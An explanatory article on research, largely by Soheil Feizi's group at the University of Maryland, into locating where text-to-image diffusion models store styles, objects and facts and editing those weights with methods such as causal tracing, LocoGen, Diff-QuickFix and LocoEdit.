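# Locating and editing visual knowledge in text-to-image models: research at the University of Maryland

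## The research question and the parts of a text-to-image model

Knowledge localization in text-to-image models is the study of which parts of a model store what it has learned about artistic styles, objects and facts. The models studied are diffusion models, which make an image from a written prompt by removing noise step by step. Soheil Feizi's group at the University of Maryland has worked on the subject since 2023, largely with Adobe Research. The group asks, for example, which of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) supply the style when the model generates "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and whether someone can change only those weights without retraining the model.

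Much of the interest is in concept removal, which means changing a model so that it no longer generates a chosen style, object or kind of content. Researchers also call this ablation, erasure or unlearning.

The core of the work is three papers, whose lead authors are Samyadeep Basu, Keivan Rezaei and Arman Zarei. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) uses causal tracing to locate knowledge in Stable Diffusion, corrupting the concept in the prompt and then restoring one layer at a time. It also proposes an editing method, Diff-QuickFix. Basu, a doctoral student under Feizi, began this paper as an intern at Adobe Research and did most of it there. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, ICML 2024) covers newer models such as SD-XL and DeepFloyd,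 with another search method, LocoGen, and a matching editing method, LocoEdit. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) studies a newer type of network using attention contribution, a measure of how strongly each word acts on the image at each layer. The 2025 paper acknowledges funding from TRAILS, the US National Science Foundation's Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, as well as military grants and awards from Meta and Capital One.

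### From the prompt to the image

Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model analyzed in the first paper, is now old, but its parts are easy to tell apart.

The prompt goes first to the text encoder, which splits "a house in the style of Van Gogh" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text half of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. This encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a small feed-forward network. In the self-attention layers, as in GPT, a token can draw on information from the tokens before it but not from those after it. Of the two vectors for "Van" and "Gogh", only the second can therefore hold information about the whole name. This makes the last subject token, the final token of the phrase that names the concept, a natural place to look for knowledge about that concept.

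The image starts as random noise in a small grid of numbers, called the latent, rather than in pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, which Stable Diffusion uses. An autoencoder compresses pictures into latents, and all the denoising happens on the latent grid. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a color image of 256 × 256 pixels becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position, 1/48 as many numbers as in the original image.

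The words meet the picture in the cross-attention layers of the denoising network. Each such layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\mathbf{c},\quad V=W_V\,\mathbf{c}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's current representation of it, $\mathbf{c}$ stands for the prompt vectors, $d$ is the length of a query or key vector, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned weight matrices. At each position in the image, the layer compares one query with every token's key. The softmax turns these comparisons into proportions that add up to one, and the layer mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. For example, a position in the sky might draw mostly on "Gogh", while a position on the wall might draw more on "house". The prompt enters only through $W_K$ and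 $W_V$, so changing those two matrices changes what the words contribute at that layer, which LocoEdit makes use of.

The network estimates the noise in the latent. A sampling rule removes part of that noise, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the network. This repeats for a fixed number of steps. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

Training teaches the network this one skill. The procedure takes a real image with its caption, compresses the image to a latent $z_0$, and mixes in a known amount of noise:

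$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\mathbf{c},t)\right\|_2^2 .$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ is the random Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at step $t$; it falls toward zero as $t$ grows, until only noise is left. The denoising network is $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate, averaged over noise samples and steps. This loss measures only how well the network predicts noise given the caption, so it doesn't determine which layers store information about Van Gogh's brushwork. That information could be in one layer or spread across many, so the group's question requires experiments and can't be answered from the model's design.

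One more formula matters, because the experiments run with it switched on. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to work both with and without its conditioning input (the prompt, in a text-to-image model), by replacing that input with an empty token at random during training. When generating, the model makes both estimates at each step and combines them:

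$$\hat\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\mathbf{c},t)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\mathbf{c},t)+w\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\mathbf{c},t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right).$$

The first term on the right is the estimate with the prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the estimate without it. Their difference is the prompt's contribution, which the guidance strength $w$ (which Basu and colleagues write as $\alpha$) amplifies. At $w=0$ the formula gives the estimate with the prompt. Higher values yield images of better quality but less variety. Some papers instead use a scale $s=1+w$, so a guidance scale of 1 in those papers means no guidance.

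### UNet and diffusion transformer

The denoising network comes in two designs. In Stable Diffusion v1 it is a UNet, a mostly convolutional network in which down blocks shrink the latent grid in stages, a mid block works on the coarsest version, and up blocks enlarge the grid again. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in the UNet of v1.4. They list 16 cross-attention layers, spread across all three kinds of block; the others are self-attention, feed-forward and convolutional residual (ResNet) layers.

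Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the UNet with a plain stack of transformer blocks, called a diffusion transformer. Their network cuts the latent grid into square patches, turns each patch into a token and passes the sequence through the blocks in order. A 32 × 32 latent cut into 2 × 2 patches gives 256 tokens, and that number stays the same through the last block. The largest of these models beat all earlier diffusion models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The models took class labels as input, not sentences, and later designs added text in different ways. The table compares Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the three transformers that Zarei and colleagues studied.

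| Model | Denoising network | How the prompt enters | Size of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | UNet | CLIP vectors, through cross-attention | 70 layers, 16 of them cross-attention |
| PixArt-α | Diffusion transformer | Vectors from the T5 text encoder, through cross-attention | 28 blocks |
| SANA | Diffusion transformer | Vectors from a small language model, through cross-attention | 10 blocks |
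| FLUX | Diffusion transformer | A separate prompt branch that meets the image branch in shared attention layers | 57 blocks |

The change from UNets to transformers matters for localization. A UNet's layers differ in type and resolution, so it would not be surprising if some specialized in, say, texture. Transformer blocks are much more alike in design, so any specialization among them has to come mostly from training. FLUX adds a further complication because its blocks update the prompt vectors along with the image, whereas every block in PixArt-α receives the same prompt vectors. In FLUX, the vector for "Gogh" at block 5 therefore differs from the one at block 50.

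According to *oboro* (2025), UNets were the mainstream architecture until about 2023. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via $\mu$P* (2025) describes transformers as their replacement in advanced models. The group's 2024 results on Stable Diffusion v1 and v2, SD-XL and DeepFloyd therefore concern an older generation of models.

### CLIP-Score

To find out whether a style has vanished from thousands of images, researchers need an automatic judge. The usual one in this work is CLIP-Score, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, devised for a different job, grading captions that machines write for photographs. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a text into another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, rescaled:

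$$\text{CLIP-S}=2.5\cdot\max\left(\cos(\mathbf{e}_{\text{text}},\mathbf{e}_{\text{image}}),\,0\right).$$

The factor of 2.5 is used because the cosines in practice range only from about 0 to 0.4. Basu defines the score as the plain cosine in *Interpretable Generative AI*, a set of slides for ICLR. The first paper quotes values between 0.21 and 0.29 in its text, so a difference of a few hundredths has to be treated as substantial.

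When the researchers restore a layer, a high score indicates that Van Gogh's style has returned. They also use the score to test edits meant to remove that style, by scoring the new images against the artist's name. In that case, a low score suggests that the edit worked.

The CLIP score is fairly reliable for plain objects. Hessel and colleagues tested it on FOIL, a dataset by Shekhar and others in which one noun phrase in a correct caption is replaced with a wrong one, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher 87% of the time. The score did worse on news captions, which require background knowledge, and a prompt about who holds an office is arguably more like a news caption than a description of a plain object. Zarei and colleagues consider CLIP less reliable for style and use a dedicated measure of style similarity there. Stable Diffusion v1 also encodes its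 prompts with a CLIP model, so the score and the image model may share blind spots.

Even with a perfect judge, the score would have a more basic limit. It measures how much an image resembles a text, so a low score after an edit shows only that the model did not produce anything very like Van Gogh for the prompts tried. The knowledge could still be intact in the weights, where other prompts could retrieve it. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own first method, which edits the text encoder and leaves the concepts in the UNet.

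### The precedent in language models

The idea of locating knowledge in a model and editing it there came from work on language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model answered "Seattle", and they recorded every internal activation. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually lost the answer. In the last run, they kept the noise but restored one clean activation, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that activation mattered for producing the answer. They measured this with the indirect effect, which is the probability of the right answer with the activation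 restored minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last subject token, raised it by 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues tested feed-forward and attention layers separately at that token, the feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's last token.

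Then they tested the conclusion by editing. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a lookup table in which a key vector $k_*$ (the subject) retrieves a value vector $v_*$ (what the model recalls about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, an optimizer first finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and a formula then writes it into the matrix:

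$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ is an estimate, made from Wikipedia text, of how keys usually vary. It limits the edit's effect on other keys, so that other facts change as little as possible. This last step is a closed-form edit, which means that a formula gives the weight change directly, without gradient training. Diff-QuickFix and LocoEdit also use closed-form edits.

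*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing result on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, and uses it to choose layers 3 to 10 for editing. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported "surprising differences" between causality-based localization and knowledge editing in language models, so the layer where tracing finds the strongest effect may not be the best one to edit. The same doubt applies to text-to-image models, which are also harder to search because they have two networks, one of which runs dozens of times per image. Meng and colleagues could measure the exact probability of the word "Seattle", but an image provides no such number for "Van Gogh", so much of the evidence relies on CLIP-Score.

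### Why anyone would remove a concept

Image generators learn from billions of captioned pictures that nobody has checked individually. Stable Diffusion can sometimes reproduce a training image exactly when given its caption, and Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's weights store knowledge of particular works. Their first concern is copied artistic style. Basu's slides label the Van Gogh example a surrogate for copyrighted styles, and the paper's list of styles to remove also includes those of Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann, who are working artists. Trademarked characters are a similar case, which they test with R2D2, Snoopy and Nemo. The aim is for a prompt about R2D2 to produce a generic robot.

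Outdated facts need to be replaced, not just removed. Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew Queen Elizabeth for "the British Monarch" and Donald Trump for "the President of the United States", and the 2023 paper aimed to change these to Charles and Joe Biden. The second correction is now outdated too, which supports the case for inexpensive edits, since retraining a large model for each such change would be far too expensive.

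Zarei and colleagues made unsafe content an explicit target in their 2025 paper, which includes nudity and gore among the kinds of knowledge to locate. Basu also names misinformation and deepfakes as risks that editing might reduce. Edits for these purposes must be harder to circumvent than other edits, because someone who wants a deepfake may try a hundred prompts, or retrain the weights if they are public. Someone who wants a picture of the current president has no reason to work around a correction.

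## How the group locates styles, objects and facts

The group's three methods for locating knowledge are causal tracing, LocoGen and attention contribution. The group applied each successive method to newer models, and developed LocoGen after causal tracing gave poor results on some of them.

### Causal tracing

Basu and colleagues started in 2023 by adapting Meng and colleagues' clean, corrupted and restored runs to Stable Diffusion v1.4. For a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", they add noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", which removes the style from the image. They then restore one layer's clean activations at every denoising step and count the layer as causal if the style returns.

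The measure is again the indirect effect, here the part of the concept's influence on the image that passes through one layer. CLIP-Score takes the place of the probability of the right answer, and Basu and colleagues average the following difference over captions $c$ for each layer $a_i$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_i)=\left|\,\text{CLIPScore}\big(\mathbf{x}^{\text{restored}}(a_i),c\big)-\text{CLIPScore}\big(\mathbf{x}^{\text{corr}},c\big)\right|.$$

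The corrupted image for a caption is the same whichever layer they restore, so in practice they report only the first of the two scores. This normally doesn't change the ranking of the layers, but the reported scores don't show how much restoring each layer improved on the corrupted image.

Basu and colleagues also set a CLIP-Score threshold to separate causal from non-causal layers, basing it on a small number of human judgments. For 10 prompts per attribute, people marked whether each restored image matched its caption. The researchers then took the layers that passed on all 10 prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP-Score, and used the lowest average as the threshold.

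After setting the thresholds, they ran the test automatically on a larger set of captions. The set had 168 captions about objects (24 everyday objects in 7 places), 560 about style (80 objects in 7 styles), 560 about color and 56 about action (14 animals doing 4 things). They also wrote captions about viewpoint and number, but left those attributes out of the main analysis because the unmodified model often got them wrong.

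Causal layers were spread throughout the UNet's 70 layers, most densely in the up blocks, and they differed by attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, color or action. A ResNet layer in the second down block brought back objects, and a feed-forward layer in the same block brought back color. The cross-attention layer in the mid block brought back only action. Most cross-attention layers were not causal, which Basu and colleagues had not expected.

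In a further test, they replaced the whole prompt embedding with noise at every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring the same ResNet layer still produced the right object in the examples shown. By that point, the image representation evidently carried enough information to produce the object without further input from the prompt.

Of the text encoder's 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer brought the concept back, and only at the last subject token. This held for all four attributes and for the larger CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion v2.1. In GPT, by contrast, Meng and colleagues had found the strongest effects in feed-forward layers in the middle of the model. The first self-attention layer comes directly after the noise enters, so restoring it may work partly by undoing the damage before it reaches later layers. Weight edits, a separate check, succeeded at this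 layer but not at later self-attention layers.

In 2024, Basu and colleagues repeated the tracing on two newer models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd, and found no single causal state in the text encoders of either. Only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL's UNet were causal, and DeepFloyd's UNet had no strong causal layer. SD-XL combines two CLIP-type encoders and DeepFloyd uses T5, so they concluded that a single causal state arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder alone. Their results fit this conclusion, but they compared only a handful of models.

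### LocoGen

Normally, all $M$ cross-attention layers of a UNet receive the same prompt vectors. Instead of using noise, LocoGen gives a few of these layers the vectors of a second prompt that omits the concept. For example, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while two receive "a painting". If the Van Gogh style disappears from the image, those two are controlling layers for that style.

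Testing every possible set of layers would take too long. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, and there are about 12 million ways to choose 5 of them. Basu and colleagues therefore consider only windows of $m$ adjacent layers, which leaves 66 candidates in that case. For a window starting at layer $j$, they generate an image $I_i^{(j)}$ for each of $N$ original prompts $T_i$ and compute

$$a_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}\big(T_i,\,I_i^{(j)}\big).$$

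For styles and objects, the group chooses the window with the lowest $a_j$, because the image should no longer match the original prompt. For facts, they score the image against the new answer (such as "Joe Biden" for the US president) and choose the window with the highest score. They look for the smallest $m$ at which some window passes a CLIP-Score threshold. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, this $m$ was 2. For the other models, they searched only around the same proportion of layers.

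The table gives the first layer of each window.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts | Window size $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 (2 for style in the main text) |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 to 5 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | varies with the prompt | 12 (US president), 6 (British monarch) | 3 |

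The paper gives inconsistent window sizes for SD-XL. The main text lists 3 layers for style and facts and 5 for objects, a figure caption lists 5 for facts, and an appendix lists 5 for the whole model. In every case, the window is at most 5 layers out of 70.

The layer numbers are also easy to misread, because the appendix lists key and value matrices separately, giving 32 entries for the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5. One caption refers to nine layers from layer 8 to the end, which is consistent with numbering the 16 layers from 1. Under that numbering, style enters at the first two cross-attention layers of the up blocks. Objects and facts enter at the two preceding layers, which are the last cross-attention layer of the down blocks and the only one in the mid block.

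OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion that its makers trained further on images from Midjourney, another image generator. Its locations match those of v1.5, so Basu and colleagues suggest that location depends more on architecture than on training data. The evidence for this is weak because OpenJourney started from Stable Diffusion's weights and may have inherited the locations. Stable Diffusion v2.1 has a similar UNet, yet its objects and facts are in different places, possibly because of its different text encoder.

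In DeepFloyd, the location depends on the prompt, not on the type of knowledge. There is no window for style in general, so locating a third painter's style would require another search.

The group had chosen these windows using CLIP-Score, so it also ran a study with human raters. Five raters compared 132 pairs of images, each with one image from the unmodified model and one made with the second prompt in the located window. The pairs covered every model in the table except DeepFloyd. A rating of 1 meant that the concept was unchanged, and 5 meant that it was fully removed or replaced. The reported success rate of 92.58% counts every rating above 1, however slight the change. Only about 53% of the 660 ratings were 4 or higher. The share was 86.67% for facts, 62.22% for objects and 37.5% for style, so in most cases using the second prompt in the located layers reduced an artist's style without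 removing it. Every pair used a located window, so the study can't show how much worse other windows would have done.

In the located layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5, the group also compared how each of 1,280 neurons in the key and value embeddings responded to prompts with and without an artist's name. They then switched off the neurons whose responses differed most. Switching off 50 or 100 neurons removed much of the style. Image quality fell as more neurons were switched off, probably because the same neurons also carry information about other attributes.

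### Why the two methods disagree about cross-attention

Cross-attention layers mostly failed the 2023 test, but a few of them controlled the image in the 2024 experiment. Both results can be right because the experiments measure different things.

Restoring a layer tests whether that layer alone can bring a concept back. A single cross-attention layer is unlikely to do so, because its clean output adds some of Van Gogh's style at only one point in the network, while the other 15 cross-attention layers still supply the corrupted prompt. Self-attention and ResNet layers work on the image representation, which in the clean run already contains whatever the prompt has contributed so far. For example, the first self-attention layer runs before any cross-attention layer in each step, so its clean activations can contain Van Gogh's style only because earlier steps put that style into the latent.

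Swapping a layer's prompt tests whether the image depends on what that layer receives from the prompt. Basu and colleagues call this a direct effect because they change the layer's own input instead of repairing a corrupted run. The term is slightly loose, since the change still reaches the image through the later layers. LocoGen tests only cross-attention layers, so it could not have found a controlling layer of any other type.

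Neither experiment directly shows where knowledge is stored. Causal tracing copies activations, which are temporary values computed during a single run, and a layer can pass on a style that other layers' weights produced. LocoGen gets closer to the weights, because the key and value matrices in the window have to turn the vector for "Gogh" into something that leads to his brushstrokes, but later layers might still hold the details. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly notes that transformers in general can represent the same information in many places, and that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. The claim that layer 8 stores Van Gogh's style is therefore best read as meaning that the style enters the image there.

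### Attention contribution

For diffusion transformers, Zarei and colleagues avoid the search over windows. They generate images normally and measure how much the concept's tokens add to the image at each block. The contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\left\|\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,\mathbf{v}^{h}_{j}W^{h}_{o}\right\|_2 .$$

The sum runs over the $H$ attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. In each head, $\mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the proportion of attention that image token $i$ gives to text token $j$, $\mathbf{v}^h_j$ is the text token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. The formula measures the size of the word's contribution. Attention weights alone could be misleading, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still have a value vector that changes little. Zarei and colleagues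 average the result over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, then select the $K$ blocks with the highest scores.

A high score shows that a word has a large effect at a block, but not that the effect is to produce the concept in question. The group checks this with LocoGen's intervention, which gives the top $K$ blocks a neutral prompt while the others keep the original. In FLUX, the prompt vectors change from block to block, so the group runs the model on both prompts and replaces the text input of the chosen blocks with the corresponding input from the neutral run.

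The group built a dataset of prompts called LOCK (Localization of Knowledge), which is much larger than the earlier probe set. GPT-4o generated the concepts for every category except style, which uses artists from the online encyclopedia WikiArt.

| Category | Concepts | Example | Neutral replacement | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic style | 1,108 | style of Van Gogh | a painting | 55,400 |
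| Copyrighted characters | 31 | the Batman | a character | 1,550 |
| Unsafe content | 50 | a dead body covered in blood | a person | 1,500 |
| Celebrities | 30 | Albert Einstein | a person | 1,350 |
| Places | 20 | the Eiffel Tower | a place | 600 |
| Animals | 40 | a black panther | an animal | 2,000 |

Almost 90% of the prompts are about style, so the results for the other categories are based on far fewer examples. Zarei and colleagues use CLIP and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to judge whether a concept is still in the image. For style they use Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD).

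Knowledge was most concentrated in SANA, mainly in a narrow group of its 10 blocks. In PixArt-α it was spread more widely over the 28 blocks, although some blocks repeatedly ranked high. In FLUX, the concentration varied by category. Swapping the prompt in only 2 of its 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, while knowledge of animals was much more spread out.

Styles also differ in how many blocks they occupy. In PixArt-α, 4 blocks were enough to suppress about 80% of the artists' styles, while Picasso's typically needed 6 to 8 and Van Gogh's about 12. Zarei and colleagues present Picasso's style as an example of a localized one, but by these figures it needs more blocks than most. They asked GPT-4o what the groups of artists had in common, and it answered that abstract, simple styles needed fewer blocks and detailed, textured ones more. This explanation is plausible, but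 it was inferred after the fact from a list of names and is supported by a few sample images.

Zarei and colleagues also compared the ranking with a brute-force search through all 28 windows of 6 adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. Swapping the prompt in the best window lowered the CLIP-Score by 0.0232. Swapping it in the 6 blocks with the highest attention contribution lowered the score by 0.0194, or 84% as much, and finding those blocks took about 1/28 of the time. The ranking did slightly worse even though it wasn't limited to adjacent blocks, so it finds a good set of blocks but not the best one. It also doesn't show how many blocks a concept needs, so they still have to swap prompts and score the images to find that number.

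### Extensions by other groups

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, looked for the layers that determine the words written in an image, such as those on a sign. They point out that LocoGen's method of feeding in a second prompt doesn't suit models like Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, whose text vectors change from layer to layer. For Stable Diffusion 3, they instead saved the text keys and values from a run with the second prompt and inserted them one layer at a time. Only 3 of 70 layers controlled the written words in SD-XL, 1 of 22 in DeepFloyd and 1 of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. In DeepFloyd, a narrow skill can therefore have a fixed location, even though the locations of styles and facts vary with the prompt.

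*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) applied the approach to image generators that don't use diffusion. Intervening on the 5% of attention routes that the method located removed the target concept and left the background mostly intact. Intervening on a random 5% weakened the concept only slightly and badly damaged the rest of the image. By contrast, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) added noise to each of the 30 blocks of a video model in turn and found that influence over physical plausibility was spread across the whole depth of the network, with a peak in the early blocks.

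In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced connections between much smaller units in FLUX. They trained networks called transcoders to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using features that people can interpret, then calculated how strongly earlier features drive later ones. In a version of FLUX that takes only four denoising steps, text accounted for 89.9% of this influence at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it. Causal tracing and LocoGen intervene at every step, so they can't detect this difference. Mazur and colleagues also broke a watercolor style down into five simpler features, including haze and pastel colors. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure it on a larger set of prompts.

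## How the located weights are edited

The group's edits redirect a concept to a replacement. For example, after an edit, "Van Gogh" should affect the image roughly as "painting" did before. Diff-QuickFix (2023) and LocoEdit (2024) compute the new weights in closed form, while the 2025 work on diffusion transformers trains a few blocks by gradient descent.

### Diff-QuickFix

Diff-QuickFix changes only the output matrix of the first self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the layer that causal tracing had pointed to. This matrix transforms the result of the attention calculation. Basu and colleagues leave the layer's query, key and value matrices unchanged.

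They start with pairs of captions, such as "Van Gogh" and "painting". For pair $i$, the vector $k_i$ is what reaches the output matrix at the last subject token of the concept, and $v_i$ is what the original output matrix $W'$ produces for the replacement. The new matrix $W$ minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|Wk_i-v_i\right\|_2^2+\lambda\left\|W-W'\right\|_2^2 .$$

The sum is small when the new matrix turns every concept into its replacement. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes changes to the weights. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $W(\lambda I+\sum k_ik_i^\top)=\lambda W'+\sum v_ik_i^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and therefore

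$$W=\Big(\lambda W'+\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

With one pair, this simplifies to

$$W=W'+\frac{(v-W'k)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda+k^{\top}k}.$$

At $\lambda=0$, the Diff-QuickFix update is the ROME update with the identity matrix in place of $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text to protect other facts. Diff-QuickFix needs no such text, but its formula does not account for which other vectors the encoder commonly uses.

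A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Let $W'$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let $k=(1,0)$ stand for "Van Gogh" and $v=(0,1)$ for "painting". The edited matrix is then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\dfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}&0\\[2mm]\dfrac{1}{1+\lambda}&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Input | Output before the edit | Output at $\lambda=0.01$ | Output at $\lambda=1$ |
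|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), "Van Gogh" | (1, 0) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1), "painting" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), an overlapping concept | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.01, 1.39) | (0.3, 1.1) |

At $\lambda=0.01$ the edit to "Van Gogh" is nearly complete, but the overlapping concept, which could be another painter, also loses almost all of its first coordinate, although it wasn't a target. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 roughly halves this damage but leaves half of "Van Gogh" in place. The vector (0, 1) doesn't overlap with "Van Gogh", so it doesn't change at either setting.

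The output for any input $x$ shifts by $(v-W'k)$ times $k^\top x/(\lambda+k^\top k)$, so the side effect is proportional to the overlap $k^\top x$. A prompt that evokes Van Gogh without naming him, such as "Starry Night painting", may overlap too little with the edited vector for the edit to work. The replacement also has to be something the model can already draw, because the original weights produce $v$. For example, the edit can connect "the President of the United States" to Joe Biden's name, but it can't add his face if the model hasn't already learned it.

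### What Diff-QuickFix changed

Basu and colleagues compared Diff-QuickFix with two methods that fine-tune the UNet. Concept Ablation, by Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, trains the model to treat prompts about a concept as if they named something more general. ESD, by Gandikota and colleagues, erases concepts using training data that the model generates. The three methods lowered the CLIP-Score for styles and objects by similar amounts.

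Basu and colleagues report that Diff-QuickFix makes an edit in under a second, about 1,000 times faster than fine-tuning. Their chart of editing times shows 1 second for Diff-QuickFix and roughly 6 and 6.5 minutes for fine-tuning, a factor of 360 to 390, so the 1,000-fold figure implies edits of about 0.4 seconds. Fine-tuning for 50 artists one after another would take about five hours, whereas Diff-QuickFix's formula covers all 50 in one calculation.

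The location of the edit mattered. When Basu and colleagues applied the same formula to the text encoder's other 11 self-attention layers, the CLIP-Score for the concept stayed high and the images changed little. This is some of the group's best evidence that localization can guide editing, a link that *Does Localization Inform Editing?* had questioned for language models. However, the comparison covers only self-attention layers, so it doesn't show that editing one of the encoder's feed-forward layers would fail.

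For facts, they wrote five pairs, one each for the US president, the US vice president, the British monarch, the president of Brazil and the captain of England's Test cricket team. For the US president, the score against a caption with the correct name rose from 0.22 to 0.29, and the score against the outdated name fell from 0.28 to 0.23. Two of the pairs did not correct a definite error, since the unedited model had drawn a mixture of US politicians for the vice president and a random English player for the cricket captain.

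Removing ten concepts at once, five styles and five objects, gave scores similar to removing one at a time. In a larger test, Basu and colleagues removed the styles of 50 artists together, and the average score against the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. They don't report what an image with no trace of the style would score. As a rough comparison, images of the wrong president in the president edit scored 0.22 against the right name, so the style removal looks fairly thorough, at least for prompts that name the artist.

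To measure side effects, they edited one of the ten concepts and then generated the other nine, whose scores were nearly the same as before the edit. This suggests that an edit does little damage to concepts that probably overlap little with the edited one, as with Van Gogh and R2D2. It is weaker evidence about closely related concepts, where the formula predicts the most damage. The set includes "cat" and "Grumpy Cat", which share a final word, but each edit gets one combined score for all nine other concepts, so a large change in one of them could be hard to see.

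### LocoEdit

Diff-QuickFix depends on a single causal layer in the text encoder, which SD-XL and DeepFloyd lack. LocoEdit, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead edits the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers that LocoGen identifies.

The calculation is almost the same. Each row of $X_o$ is the text encoder's vector for the last subject token of an original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh". Each row of $X_t$ is the corresponding vector for the replacement prompt. With $\hat W$ as the old key or value matrix, LocoEdit looks for the $W$ that minimizes

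$$\left\|X_oW-X_t\hat W\right\|_2^2+\lambda\left\|W-\hat W\right\|_2^2 .$$

The new weights should therefore do to the original prompt what the old weights did to the replacement. The published derivation contains a slip here. It defines a matrix $Y_{\text{orig}}=X_oW$, which includes the unknown $W$, and then uses an undefined $Y_{\text{target}}$ in the solution. The quantity it needs is $Y_{\text{target}}=X_t\hat W$. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

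$$X_o^{\top}\big(X_oW-Y_{\text{target}}\big)+\lambda\big(W-\hat W\big)=0,$$

$$W=\big(X_o^{\top}X_o+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(X_o^{\top}Y_{\text{target}}+\lambda\hat W\big).$$

Substituting $X_t\hat W$ for $Y_{\text{target}}$ shows more clearly what the edit does:

$$W=M\hat W,\qquad M=\big(X_o^{\top}X_o+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(X_o^{\top}X_t+\lambda I\big).$$

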